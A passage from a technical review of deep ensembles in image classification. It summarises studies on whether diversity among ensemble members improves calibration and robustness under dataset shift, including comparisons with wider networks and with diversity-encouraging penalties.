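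More disagreement does not guarantee good calibration either. Yiding Jiang and colleagues had reported that the rate at which two trained networks disagree on unlabelled data estimates their error rate, and proved that this follows if the ensemble is calibrated in a particular sense. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, tested whether that calibration holds as disagreement increases. They trained 25 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and measured expected calibration error on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 as they included images with more disagreement. The error rose with disagreement on both sets and was higher overall on CINIC-10. They found the same pattern on ImageNet and on PACS, a set that mixes photographs with paintings, cartoons and sketches.

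Kirsch and Gal's disagreement rate is $U(\bar p)$, so it normally includes the members' own uncertainty. In one version they replaced each member's prediction with its top class, which removes that uncertainty so that the rate measures only disagreement. Calibration still worsened as the rate rose. This does not show that diversity harms calibration, because they compared inputs to one ensemble, not ensembles with more and less similar members. Difficult images probably cause both the disagreement and the miscalibration. But the result does mean that the extra disagreement on such images fails to adjust confidence by the right amount.

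### One wide network against four ordinary ones

Abe and colleagues next looked for a single network that matched an ensemble, comparing four ResNet-18s (18-layer residual networks) with one WideResNet-18-4, which has the same depth but more filters per layer. The two were almost equally good on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1.

| | Four ResNet-18s | One WideResNet-18-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 94.3% |
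| Accuracy, CIFAR-10.1 | 86.1% | 86.3% |
| Brier score, CIFAR-10 | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Brier score, CIFAR-10.1 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

Equal averages could hide different behaviour on individual images, so they also computed the gain on each image. They subtracted the ensemble's Brier score, and separately the wide network's, from that of one ordinary ResNet-18. The two gains had a correlation of 0.81 across images on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. The ensemble and the wide network mostly improved the same images.

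Part of that correlation arises because both gains are measured against the same ResNet-18, and any better model has room to improve on images that the ResNet-18 got badly wrong. Abe and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with two ensembles and with two single networks of similar performance. They found no significant difference between those pairings and the original pairing of an ensemble with a wide network. The ensemble's gains thus resemble a wide network's about as closely as another wide network's would. The team got a similar result on CINIC-10 with an ensemble of VGG-11 networks, an older and simpler design. That ensemble was 67.9% accurate and the wide network 68.8%, and both had a Brier score of about 0.48.

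An ensemble improves on its members' average Brier score by the variance between their predictions, which is a measure of their diversity. If a wider network improves on the same images, that variance also indicates where extra capacity would help. Abe and colleagues conclude that diversity can be used to estimate how much improvement to expect from a larger network.

The comparison matched the ensemble and the single wide network on performance, not on size. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, describe the wide network as having four times the width of a ResNet-18. If so, it has roughly sixteen times as many weights as one ResNet-18 and four times as many as the ensemble. The comparison also provides little direct evidence about calibration, because two models can have the same accuracy and Brier score while one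 has better calibration and the other better resolution.

### Effective robustness

A third experiment covered many more models. In 2020 Rohan Taori and colleagues had plotted the accuracy of many networks on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data and found that the points fall close to a line. Few networks have effective robustness, meaning better performance under shift than their in-distribution performance predicts. For example, if networks with 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 usually reach 86% on CIFAR-10.1, a network that has 94% on CIFAR-10 but reaches 89% on CIFAR-10.1 would have effective robustness.

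Abe and colleagues tested whether a single larger network does as well as an ensemble. They reused 137 CIFAR-10 networks of 32 designs and 78 ImageNet networks, each of a different design, and trained more of their own. Some ensembles combined four networks of one design. Others combined four picked at random from existing networks of similar accuracy, so the members could differ in design and training as well as random initialization. They also included 18 models that imitate an ensemble within one network, for example by using dropout.

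All of these ensembles fell along the same line as the single networks, for error rate, NLL and the Brier score. Mixing designs gave no extra robustness. The table shows how much of the variation between models' scores under shift is explained by their in-distribution scores, with single networks and ensembles pooled. A value of 1 would mean that a straight line predicts the scores under shift perfectly.

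| $R^2$ | CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 | ImageNet to ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.85 | 0.995 |
| NLL | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Brier score | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Squared calibration error | 0.79 | 0.11 |

The appendix table for CIFAR-10.1 repeats the CINIC-10 figures exactly, so it is no evidence of how closely results on CIFAR-10.1 follow the line. On heavily corrupted images, single networks often deviated from the line, but the ensembles overlapped with them there too.

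This is consistent with the finding that ensembles do better than their members under shift. An ensemble of four networks also does better than its members on familiar images, and Abe and colleagues claim that a single network that matched the ensemble on those images would also match it under shift.

### Why they squared the calibration error

The last row of the table uses a different measure from the rest of the literature on ensembles under shift. Abe and colleagues first tried ECE, but a single network's ECE on familiar data hardly predicted its ECE on shifted data. With no line, there is nothing for an ensemble to be above or below. They turned instead to the root of the expected squared calibration error:

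$$\mathrm{rESCE} = \sqrt{\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\left(\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\right)^2}$$

The square of rESCE is the miscalibration penalty in the Brier score, which did follow a line. Squaring gives large gaps between confidence and accuracy more weight, so rESCE and ECE can rank models differently. A model whose confidence is 5 percentage points off on every input scores 0.05 on both. A model that is 20 points off on a tenth of inputs and 2 points off on the rest has a lower ECE (0.038) but a higher rESCE (0.066).

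On CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, the squared error behaved as hoped, and the ensembles were no better calibrated under shift than single networks with similar in-distribution calibration. On ImageNet, the models split by design into two branches, one with low error under shift and one with high error, and a single line explains only 11% of the variation. One possible reason is that squaring, like taking the absolute value, discards the direction of the error. Shift tends to bring an under-confident network closer to calibration and move an over-confident one further away, even if both started with the same error. The ensembles also overlapped with the single networks on ImageNet, but the squared error predicts too little there to support a firm claim about effective robustness.

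In the plots of ECE itself, the ensembles had some effective robustness from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, but on the two other pairs of datasets their ECE mostly overlapped with that of single networks. This evidence is most limited for badly corrupted photographs.

### Matching performance or matching size

Abe and colleagues found that a wider network can equal an ensemble, whereas Ovadia and colleagues found in their 2019 benchmark that doubling a network's filters brought no gain under shift. Both can be true, because Abe and colleagues' result applies only to a single network that already matches the ensemble on familiar data. Doubling the filters may not have brought the network up to the level of an ensemble of ten, in which case the linear trend implies that the ensemble would stay ahead under shift, as it did in the benchmark.

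Larger networks also do not improve on every metric at once. In *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020) trained networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, tuning the regularisation for each. For a single VGG network on CIFAR-100, the NLL before temperature scaling worsened over part of the range as the network grew, then improved again. After temperature scaling, it fell smoothly. The best temperature rose with network size for both single networks and ensembles, so larger models needed a stronger reduction in confidence. Widening a network may therefore improve its accuracy but worsen its calibration until it is recalibrated.

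Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, saw a similar tendency under natural shifts. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, including mammograms, chest X-rays, satellite images and wildlife photographs. Among networks trained from scratch, calibration tended to worsen as size increased. Ensembles of three randomly chosen models had better ECE and Brier scores under shift than their members, whichever calibration method the researchers used. These results suggest that a larger network is a poor substitute for an ensemble, but they come from separate comparisons. Neither Roschewitz and colleagues nor Zamyatin and colleagues paired each ensemble with a larger network of equal in-distribution performance.

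Whether a single network or an ensemble does better can also depend on the total number of weights. Lobacheva and colleagues compared one network with several smaller ones that had the same total number of weights, and measured accuracy and NLL after temperature scaling. The ensemble usually did better, even when the total was below the normal size of these networks. In *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov, 2020), one large WideResNet was 80.6% accurate on CIFAR-100, while an ensemble of sixteen thinner ones with the same total number of weights reached 82.52%. The ensemble was only moderately slower to train and run.

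An ensemble can thus reach a given level of performance with less computation than a single network, even if a single network at that level would be equally robust. These tests used in-distribution data, and scaling removed most of the differences in overall confidence, so they do not show which option is better calibrated under shift. Abe and colleagues found only practical reasons to prefer an ensemble to a single network that performs as well. They acknowledge that matching an ensemble with one network is not always straightforward, and they still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a model.

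### A theory for very large models

Abe and colleagues suspected that their results depend on modern networks being large enough to fit their training data perfectly, and they did not expect the same of forests of decision trees. In *When are ensembles really effective?*, Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023) found a similar difference in error rates. They proved that, under a mild condition on the ensemble, the relative reduction in error from majority voting cannot exceed the members' disagreement rate divided by their average error rate. In their experiments, this ratio tended to fall below 1 once members could fit the training data perfectly, and the gains from ensembling shrank. Forests of trees were the exception and kept gaining.

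Dern and colleagues explain why a large model and an ensemble might make the same predictions. They studied random feature models, which resemble neural networks in which only the last layer is trained. Each model computes $D$ fixed random features of the input and fits a weighted sum of them to $N$ training examples. When $D$ is larger than $N$, the model can fit every example exactly.

They proved that an infinite ensemble of such models makes the same prediction, at every input, as one infinitely wide model. For a fixed total number of features, they compared $M$ models of $D$ features each with one model of $MD$ features. Both give the same prediction on average. Averaging $M$ independent models divides the variance of the prediction by $M$, and making a single model $M$ times wider reduces it by about the same factor. When small neural networks predicted Californian house prices, ensembles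 and single networks of equal total size also made nearly equal errors.

The theory also gives a meaning to diversity. Since the average prediction is that of the infinitely wide model, the variance between members is the expected squared distance between a member and that model:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h_D(x)-h_\infty(x)\right)^2\right]$$

where $h_D$ is a model with $D$ features and $h_\infty$ the infinitely wide one. Diversity measures how much the prediction would change with more capacity, which is what Abe and colleagues inferred from their images. Because the result holds at every input, it applies to shifted data as well. It holds exactly for models without a penalty on large weights and approximately for those with a small one. Smaller models, with fewer features than training examples, do not follow it, and averaging them acts as a form of regularisation.

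These theorems are about regression, where a model outputs a number without a confidence. An ensemble of classifiers averages probabilities, not raw scores. Suppose an ensemble has two members that each classify an image into one of two classes. In one member, the first class leads by 4 points of raw score, and in the other the classes tie. The members give the first class probabilities of 0.98 and 0.50, so the ensemble gives it 0.74. A single network with the average lead of 2 points would give it 0.88. A very wide network could therefore reproduce the members' average scores exactly and still be more confident than the ensemble.

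## Training ensemble members to differ

Comparisons between existing methods cannot settle whether diversity itself improves calibration, because the methods also differ in other ways, such as their number of weights. A stronger test keeps the network design and the number of members fixed and changes only how similar the members are. If calibration under shift improves, the cause is either the extra diversity or something that changed with it. The most likely such changes are in the ensemble's accuracy and the members' own confidence, so a good experiment keeps both steady or at least reports them.

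### Different training images for each member

In *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020), Stickland and Murray came close to such an experiment. They trained four-member BatchEnsembles on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. BatchEnsemble suits the purpose because its members tend to stay very similar with the Gaussian starting values the paper used.

They made four copies of every training batch, one for each member, and altered each copy to a different degree. They tried three kinds of alteration:

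- AugMix blends an image with altered copies of itself, here at strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4.
- Random layer dropping skips some of the network's layers during training, so it alters the network instead of the image. The members skipped a layer with probability 0%, 5%, 10% and 15%.
- Adversarial changes nudge each pixel in whichever direction raises the training loss.

For an image $x$ with label $y$, the adversarial copy is

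$$\tilde{x} = x + \frac{m}{\mathbb{E}[m]}\,u\,s\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x,y)\right)$$

where $L$ is the training loss and $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The number $m$ is 0 for about one image in eight and 1 for the rest, so the members also see some unaltered images. The strength $s$ was 0, 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15, depending on the member.

In the control for the adversarial changes, Stickland and Murray shuffled the four strengths among the members before every update, so all members got the same mix of strengths over training. In another control, every member skipped layers with probability 7.5%, the average of the four values. In the third, every member got AugMix at strength 3, slightly above the average of 2.5.

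| ECE on corrupted images (%) | CIFAR-10-C, different | CIFAR-10-C, same | CIFAR-100-C, different | CIFAR-100-C, same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 4.30 | 4.39 | 10.2 | 10.7 |
| Random layer dropping | 14.2 | 15.6 | 24.7 | 28.7 |
| Adversarial changes | 13.2 | 14.3 | 18.9 | 19.9 |

Members with different strengths had lower ECE in all six comparisons on corrupted images. On clean images they had lower ECE in five of six, the exception being adversarial changes on CIFAR-100 (4.75% against 4.49%). Error rates on corrupted images differed by at most 0.3 points within each pair, in no consistent direction, so the better calibration must have come from differences in confidence. The diversity explanation predicts this, but Stickland and Murray did not report how much their members' predictions differed.

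Giving members different amounts of an alteration improved ECE only slightly. With AugMix on CIFAR-10-C the gain is 0.09 points, and there are no error bars to show how much ECE varies between training runs. Different amounts did better in all six comparisons, which would happen by chance only once in 64 tries, so the effect may be real. But the kind of alteration mattered far more than whether members got different amounts of it. A plain BatchEnsemble had an ECE of 13.2% on CIFAR-10-C and 19.9% on CIFAR-100-C. AugMix at a single strength cut these to 4.4% and 10.7%, and varying the strength removed at most another half a point. Layer dropping was worse than no alteration, even when members had different drop probabilities.

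One sentence in their discussion mistakenly describes the calibration errors of the ensembles with uniform strengths as "generally lower", but in their tables these errors are generally higher.

### Penalising agreement

A more direct method is to add a term to the training loss that punishes members for agreeing. Applying it to training images can cost accuracy, because all the members should give the right answer there. Mehrtens, González and Mukhopadhyay (2022), in *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization*, apply it to images of pure random noise instead, which have no right answer. For each noise image they scale every member's raw class scores to a vector of length 1. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix $Y$, training maximises

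$$\log\det\left(Y^{\top}Y\right)$$

alongside the usual classification objective. For two members whose vectors meet at an angle $\theta$, the determinant is $1-\cos^2\theta$. It is zero when the vectors point the same way and reaches its maximum of 1 when they are perpendicular.

Mehrtens and colleagues trained ensembles of five 20-layer networks and ran each experiment three times. They tested deep ensembles, BatchEnsembles, and also TreeNets, in which members share the lower layers of one network and then branch. They also tested ADP (adaptive diversity promoting), an older penalty applied to the training images. The penalty is lower when members spread probability over different wrong classes and when the ensemble's prediction is more uncertain. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at the heaviest level of corruption.

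| | Accuracy, no penalty | ECE, no penalty | Accuracy, noise penalty | ECE, noise penalty | Accuracy, ADP | ECE, ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 54.3% | 17.0% | 57.9% | 13.4% | 54.9% | 12.6% |
| TreeNet | 52.3% | 23.4% | 54.5% | 21.3% | 53.5% | 18.0% |
| BatchEnsemble | 51.2% | 28.5% | 54.5% | 17.5% | 51.7% | 17.1% |

Both penalties reduced ECE for all three designs. BatchEnsemble, whose members share the most weights, improved by far the most, and its penalised versions roughly matched an ordinary deep ensemble. But the noise penalty helped the TreeNet less than it helped the deep ensemble, so sharing more weights did not always mean a larger gain.

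If the ensembles were over-confident throughout, their average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. By this estimate, the deep ensemble's average confidence was 71.3% with and without the noise penalty, and the TreeNet's was about 76% in both cases, so the penalty improved their calibration by raising accuracy. For BatchEnsemble, it also lowered average confidence from about 80% to 72%. ADP barely changed accuracy but lowered confidence by about 4 points for the deep ensemble and the TreeNet and 11 points for BatchEnsemble. Because ADP rewards uncertainty directly, its gains are weak evidence that diversity improves calibration.

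Mehrtens and colleagues say they measured ECE after temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted to the test images at each level of corruption. Nobody could do this in practice, because it requires the correct labels of the shifted images. It should also remove most general over-confidence, yet calibration errors of 17% to 28% remain. The plain BatchEnsemble has an NLL of 2.25 at this level, barely better than the 2.30 from giving all ten classes equal probability, which is odd for a model that is right half the time and has a well-fitted temperature. The scaling may not have worked as described, in which case a general fall in confidence remains a possible cause of the gains.

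On CIFAR-100, the noise penalty raised ECE at the heaviest corruption for the two designs that share weights, from 7.5% to 8.2% for the TreeNet and from 9.3% to 10.2% for BatchEnsemble. ADP cut both to about 2%, but on clean images it raised the TreeNet's ECE from 3.6% to 10.6% and the deep ensemble's from 5.5% to 12.8%. Mixup also lowered ECE at the heaviest corruption and raised it on clean images, as a general reduction in confidence would. Mehrtens and colleagues blame the large number of classes relative to the number of members.

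They also tried applying the penalty only during the first three passes through the data, but this brought no improvement, so a more diverse start was not enough. Replacing the noise with real photographs from other classes removed the benefit for the TreeNet, whose ECE returned to 23.4%. They suspect that fresh noise at every step works better than a limited set of photographs. Pushing the members' weights apart, instead of their predictions, did little for the deep ensemble or the TreeNet but cut BatchEnsemble's ECE from 28.5% to 18.2%. This fits the earlier finding that training draws BatchEnsemble's members together.

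Across the three repeated runs, the ECE of a plain BatchEnsemble had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, which is at least as large as five of the six differences that Stickland and Murray found. Their results may have varied less, because they used different networks and included milder corruptions in their averages.

Mehrtens and colleagues also tested detection, meaning whether an ensemble is less confident on images from unknown classes than on familiar ones. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a random image from an unknown class gets a lower confidence than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Detection is separate from calibration, since halving every confidence would ruin a model's calibration without changing its AUROC. With the noise penalty, the AUROC of deep ensembles trained on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.80 to 0.92, while their ECE on corrupted images fell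 only from 5.8% to 5.3%.

### Different settings and architectures

Members can also differ because engineers train them with different settings. Wenzel and colleagues vary hyperparameters, the choices made before training, such as the dropout rate and the strength of the weight penalty. They call the result a hyper-deep ensemble and build it in three steps:

1. They train many networks from the same starting weights with randomly chosen settings. A greedy rule then builds an ensemble by repeatedly adding whichever network most improves its score on held-out data.
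2. They retrain each chosen setting from several random starts.
3. They apply the greedy rule again to this larger set.

Suppose the search tries 100 settings for an ensemble of four. Training every setting from four random starts would require 400 networks, but retraining only the chosen settings adds at most 16 to the 100 already trained. The procedure can also select an ordinary deep ensemble, with one setting and four random starts, so the greedy rule mixes settings only when that does better on held-out data. Wenzel and colleagues report that the method gives better predictions and uncertainty estimates than deep ensembles on image classification.

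Zaidi, Zela and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift*, vary the architecture instead, meaning the operations in a network and the connections between them. They train a pool of networks with different architectures, generated either at random or by evolution, and pick members by a similar greedy rule. In the evolutionary version, they use the rule to select promising parents from the current population, then change one slightly, train the result and discard the oldest network.

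To check that architecture affects predictions, they first trained five architectures 20 times each on CIFAR-10 and plotted the networks on a map that places those with similar predictions close together. The networks clustered by architecture. They then compared two ensembles of 30 networks. The normalised disagreement (disagreement divided by error rate) was 0.95 for the ensemble with varied architectures and 0.77 for a deep ensemble.

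Zaidi and colleagues also prove bounds on an ensemble's NLL:

$$\min_m \mathrm{NLL}(p_m,y)\;\le\;\mathrm{NLL}(\bar p,y)\;\le\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{NLL}(p_m,y)$$

The left side is the score of an imaginary ensemble that picks its best member for each input. Diversity among members lowers this score because at least one member is more likely to be right. The actual ensemble's score may not fall with it, so the bounds suggest that diversity helps but don't guarantee it.

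In one test, on a shrunken version of ImageNet, Zaidi and colleagues compared their ensembles with a deep ensemble that used the best of 15,625 architectures. Their ensembles had lower error, NLL and ECE even though their members were worse on average than the deep ensemble's, so stronger members cannot explain the result. They also report that their ensembles were better calibrated and more robust to shift than deep ensembles across five datasets, and say that Wenzel and colleagues found similar improvements.

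Neither study isolates the effect of diversity, because both choose members by how well the whole ensemble scores on held-out data. A search over many networks may find a better combination for reasons other than disagreement. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* reports gains from tuning members together without a consistent rise in diversity. Some hyperparameters, such as label smoothing, also change the confidence of individual members.

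### Mistakes that all members share

Making ensemble members differ on the training data may not make them differ on shifted data. In *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019) raise this objection to methods that define diversity by predictions on the training set. In their example, points on a plane belong to two classes, with empty gaps between the groups of points. Many boundaries through the gaps separate the classes perfectly, so two classifiers could agree on every training point and disagree everywhere in the gaps.

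Training from different random starts gave nearly identical boundaries. Ross and colleagues also tried negative correlation learning, an older method that penalises members for making similar predictions on the training data. A weak penalty again gave identical boundaries, and a strong one reduced a member to random guessing. A carefully chosen intermediate strength moved the members' boundaries apart among the training points but left them much the same in the gaps, so the members would fail together on new data that fell there.

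The problem is worst when the training data contain a misleading cue that every member learns. In a bachelor's thesis from Delft, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) tested this by placing black silhouettes of handwritten digits on small photographs. Each digit had its own $N$ background photographs in training, so the background alone identified the digit. At test time, Hidayat paired the same backgrounds with the wrong digits.

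With few backgrounds per digit, the background cue was easy to memorise. Single networks and ensembles of eight followed it almost every time, although a network trained on the digits alone was about 94% accurate. With 32 or more backgrounds per digit, single networks mostly ignored the cue and were already more than 91% accurate. Ensembling helped only between these two ranges. At eight backgrounds per digit, an ensemble of eight was 88.4% accurate, compared with 71.3% for a single network, and the share of predictions that matched the misleading background fell from 26.9% to 16.3%.

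The largest gain was 17 points with a squared-error loss but only 5 with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. At 16 backgrounds per digit, one larger network also beat a pair of smaller networks by 25 points, with about the same total number of weights.

Hidayat measured accuracy, not calibration, but the inequality for averaged confidence implies a consequence for calibration. Members that all follow the same cue give the same wrong answer, so averaging does not lower their confidence. A low disagreement rate then indicates that the members learned the same thing, which may be wrong.

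### Differing away from the training data

Ross and colleagues answer their own objection by training members to extrapolate differently. Their method, local independence training, uses the gradient of a model's output with respect to its input. This gradient points in the direction in which a small change to the input raises the output fastest. If the gradients of two models are perpendicular, the change that most affects one leaves the other unmoved. For a patient, one model might then depend on age and the other on blood pressure, even if both give the same predictions on the training data. The method adds a penalty to the usual loss:

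$$\sum_{m}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(y\mid f_m(x))\right]+\lambda\sum_{\ell\neq m}\mathbb{E}\left[\cos^2\left(\nabla f_m(x),\nabla f_\ell(x)\right)\right]$$

Here $f_m$ is member $m$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. To test the penalty under shift, Ross and colleagues trained small networks on the half of each dataset closest to its centre and tested them on the outer half. They scored predictions by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

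| Outer half of the data | AUC, random starts | AUC, local independence | Error correlation, random starts | Error correlation, local independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Ionosphere | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Sonar | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| SPECTF | 0.83 | 0.84 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Electricity | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The members' errors became much less correlated on all five datasets, but AUC improved clearly on only two. For predicting deaths in intensive care, the method raised AUC from 0.684 to 0.711 with 1,000 training examples and made no difference with more than a million. Ross and colleagues suggest that small or selective datasets allow a wider range of models to fit equally well. None of these results concerns calibration, because AUC depends only on how a model ranks cases.

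*Diversifying Deep Ensembles* (Dereka, Karpukhin and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to photographs. Its method, saliency-diversified deep ensembles, computes a saliency map for each member, which marks the regions of the image that most influenced its prediction, and penalises members for having similar maps. This led members to rely on different regions, but on clean images the correlation between their predictions stayed at 0.59 on CIFAR-10 and fell only from 0.63 to 0.61 on CIFAR-100.

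They also measured calibration under shift. On CIFAR-100-C, their method had an ECE of 4.0%, compared with 4.7% for a plain deep ensemble. On CIFAR-10-C, the figures were 4.8% and 4.7%, a difference smaller than the spread between runs, although they describe their method as better calibrated on both datasets. Three penalties on the members' predictions or internal features did no better than the plain ensemble on CIFAR-100-C, with an ECE of 4.7% for negative correlation learning, 5.0% for ADP and 5.2% for DICE. Their method improved detection more consistently than calibration. On ImageNet, for example, AUROC for detecting very different images rose from 0.83 to 0.86, while ECE on ordinary images stayed at about 1.5%.

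Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, builds members that agree on familiar data by construction. The method starts from one finished network and makes each member in two steps. It adds a random change to the weights of a hidden layer, and then refits the next layer so that its output on a set $S$ of familiar examples stays close to the original:

$$\min_{W,b}\;\sum_{x\in S}\left\|W\tilde h(x)+b-\left(W_0h(x)+b_0\right)\right\|^2+\lambda\left(\|W-W_0\|^2+\|b-b_0\|^2\right)$$

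In this formula, $h(x)$ and $\tilde h(x)$ are the hidden layer's outputs before and after the random change, and $W_0$ and $b_0$ are the next layer's original weights. The last term keeps the new weights near the old ones. The refitted layer cancels the random change on inputs like the familiar examples, but it may not do so on other inputs, so the members can differ there.

Fort and colleagues found that variants sampled around one network became more diverse only by losing accuracy, and the correction is meant to prevent that loss. Quint tested its effect on a language model that sorts bank customers' questions into categories. With the correction, the ensemble was 92.5% accurate and had an ECE of 3.1%. With the same random changes but no correction, it was 92.1% accurate and had an ECE of 52.5%. At that accuracy, so large an error is possible only if the model is under-confident, so its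 average confidence was about 40%.

Most of Quint's results on unfamiliar data concern detection. On CIFAR-10, 50 corrected members had an AUROC of 0.916 for images from similar classes and 0.951 for very different ones, slightly better than the 0.911 and 0.946 of a deep ensemble of five. Building the members took less than two minutes once the base network was trained. The result closest to calibration under shift comes from predicting the next state of each of 11 simulated robots. Quint trained the networks on a skilled controller's movements and tested them on random ones. Perturb and Correct had the best NLL on eight of the robots. NLL also rewards accuracy, so it is unclear from these scores how much of the gain was in calibration.

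Quint reports ECE only on familiar data. For an ImageNet network, ECE fell from 9.1% to 5.4%, though part of this drop may come from a temperature fitted to familiar images. For the bank questions, it fell from 3.2% to 3.1%.

Members built this way can still agree on unfamiliar inputs, because the correction also works there when the random change affects those inputs the same way it affects familiar examples. In a separate run of the robot tests, the AUROC for random movements was at least 0.98 on three robots but 0.34 on a simulated humanoid, meaning the ensemble was usually more certain about the humanoid's unfamiliar movements than its familiar ones.

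## A large test of encouraging and discouraging diversity

Most studies that train ensemble members to differ test one method on a few networks. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained 574 ensembles with penalties that either encouraged or discouraged diversity among members. Encouraging diversity usually improved ensembles of small networks and usually harmed ensembles of the larger networks that engineers use in practice. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) had earlier reported, in *The Best Deep Ensembles Sacrifice Predictive Diversity*, that encouraging diversity almost always makes ensembles worse. The 2023 results support that conclusion only for large networks.

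### Diversity and member quality

The argument starts from the NLL, the usual training loss for classifiers. An ensemble's NLL is its members' average NLL minus a term $J$ that measures their diversity:

$$\mathrm{NLL}(\bar p,y)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{NLL}(p_m,y)-J(x,y)\qquad\qquad J(x,y)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{\bar p_y(x)}{p_{m,y}(x)}$$

Abe and colleagues call $J$ the Jensen gap. It is zero when all members give the true class the same probability, and positive otherwise. For example, if two members give the true class 0.9 and 0.5, their average NLL is 0.40. The ensemble averages these probabilities to 0.7, for an NLL of 0.36, so the gap is 0.04. The Jensen gap plays the same role for the NLL as the variance between members plays for the Brier score.

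Making members more diverse therefore helps only if their average NLL rises by less than the gap does. Forests of decision trees meet this condition. Training each tree on a random sample of the data makes the individual trees worse, but the forest improves because the trees differ more.

Ortega, Cabañas and Masegosa (2021), in *Diversity and Generalization in Neural Network Ensembles*, connect diversity to correlation. They give each member a score $f_m(x)$ on each input, which for the NLL is a rescaled version of the probability it gives the true class. Their measure of diversity is

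$$D=\mathrm{Var}_{m,x}\left[f_m(x)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{m,m'}\left[\mathrm{Cov}_x\left(f_m,f_{m'}\right)\right]$$

The diversity $D$ is the variance of the scores over all members and inputs, minus the average covariance between two members picked at random. If the total variance stays the same, less correlated members are more diverse. Ortega and colleagues prove that an ensemble's NLL is at most its members' average NLL minus $D$.

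Their theory also predicts that adding a training term that rewards diversity will have little effect on large networks. Diversity can never exceed the members' average loss, and networks that fit their training data almost perfectly have a training loss near zero, so they can have almost no diversity on that data. Ortega and colleagues tested such a term on ensembles of four. It improved ensembles of LeNet-5, a small early image network, and of a small network that predicts wine quality. It gave 20-layer residual networks little extra diversity, and they did about as well as before or worse. The tests did not include shifted data because the theory assumes that training and test data come from the same source.

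### One setting for more or less diversity

Abe and colleagues control diversity with a single number, $\gamma$. For the Jensen gap, they minimise the following loss, averaged over the training images:

$$\mathrm{NLL}(\bar p,y)+(1+\gamma)\,J(x,y)$$

At $\gamma=0$ this loss equals the members' average NLL, so each member trains as it would alone. Negative values encourage diversity by penalizing disagreement less, and positive values discourage it. At $\gamma=-1$ only the ensemble's loss remains, and the members train as if they were one network. The paper's general formula has a sign that would reverse these meanings, and one figure caption swaps the labels, but negative values encourage diversity in the formula above and throughout the results.

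They ran the same experiments with three other measures of diversity in place of the Jensen gap:

- the variance of the probabilities that members give to the true class, the measure Ortega and colleagues use;
- the JSD between each member's prediction and the average of the others';
- the JSD of all the members together, as defined earlier.

The Jensen gap and the variance depend only on the true class, while the two JSD measures take in the whole list of probabilities.

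Each ensemble had four members of the same architecture, or three on ImageNet. The small architectures were LeNet and ResNet-8, an 8-layer residual network. The large ones included ResNet-18, VGG-11, DenseNet and a wide 28-layer network. The images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

### Results for small and large networks

Abe and colleagues count an ensemble as better or worse only if its accuracy differs from that of standard ensembles by more than two standard errors. Encouraging diversity improved 73% of 86 small-network ensembles. Among 134 large-network ensembles, it worsened 61% and made no significant difference to another 29%. Some of the large-network ensembles were less accurate than a single network.

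The appendix counts results for each penalty separately. Its totals differ from those in the main text by a few ensembles.

| Encouraging diversity | Small networks, better | Small networks, worse | Large networks, better | Large networks, worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen gap | 17 of 23 | 0 of 23 | 3 of 34 | 23 of 34 |
| Variance | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 35 | 25 of 35 |
| JSD, each member against the others | 10 of 23 | 11 of 23 | 1 of 31 | 18 of 31 |
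| JSD, all members together | 16 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 7 of 34 | 17 of 34 |

All four penalties harmed large networks more often than they helped. On small networks, three of the four clearly helped, while the fourth, which compares each member with the others, helped as often as it harmed.

Discouraging diversity had nearly the opposite effect. It worsened 56% of 82 small-network ensembles and improved 4% of them. Of 149 large-network ensembles, 74% did as well as or better than standard ones.

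The percentages depend partly on which strengths $\gamma$ the researchers tried. Many of the ensembles differ only in $\gamma$, so they are not independent tests, and more extreme values would probably have produced more failures. The contrast between small and large networks is more reliable than any one percentage because it appears with several penalties and on several datasets.

The ImageNet test used ensembles of three ResNet-18s and measured diversity with the Jensen gap. Accuracy was 71.49% with standard training. When diversity was encouraged, it was 71.10% at $\gamma=-0.5$ and 70.16% at $\gamma=-0.9$. When diversity was mildly discouraged, at $\gamma=0.1$, it was 71.37%. Abe and colleagues were unable to repeat these runs, so the smallest differences may be noise.

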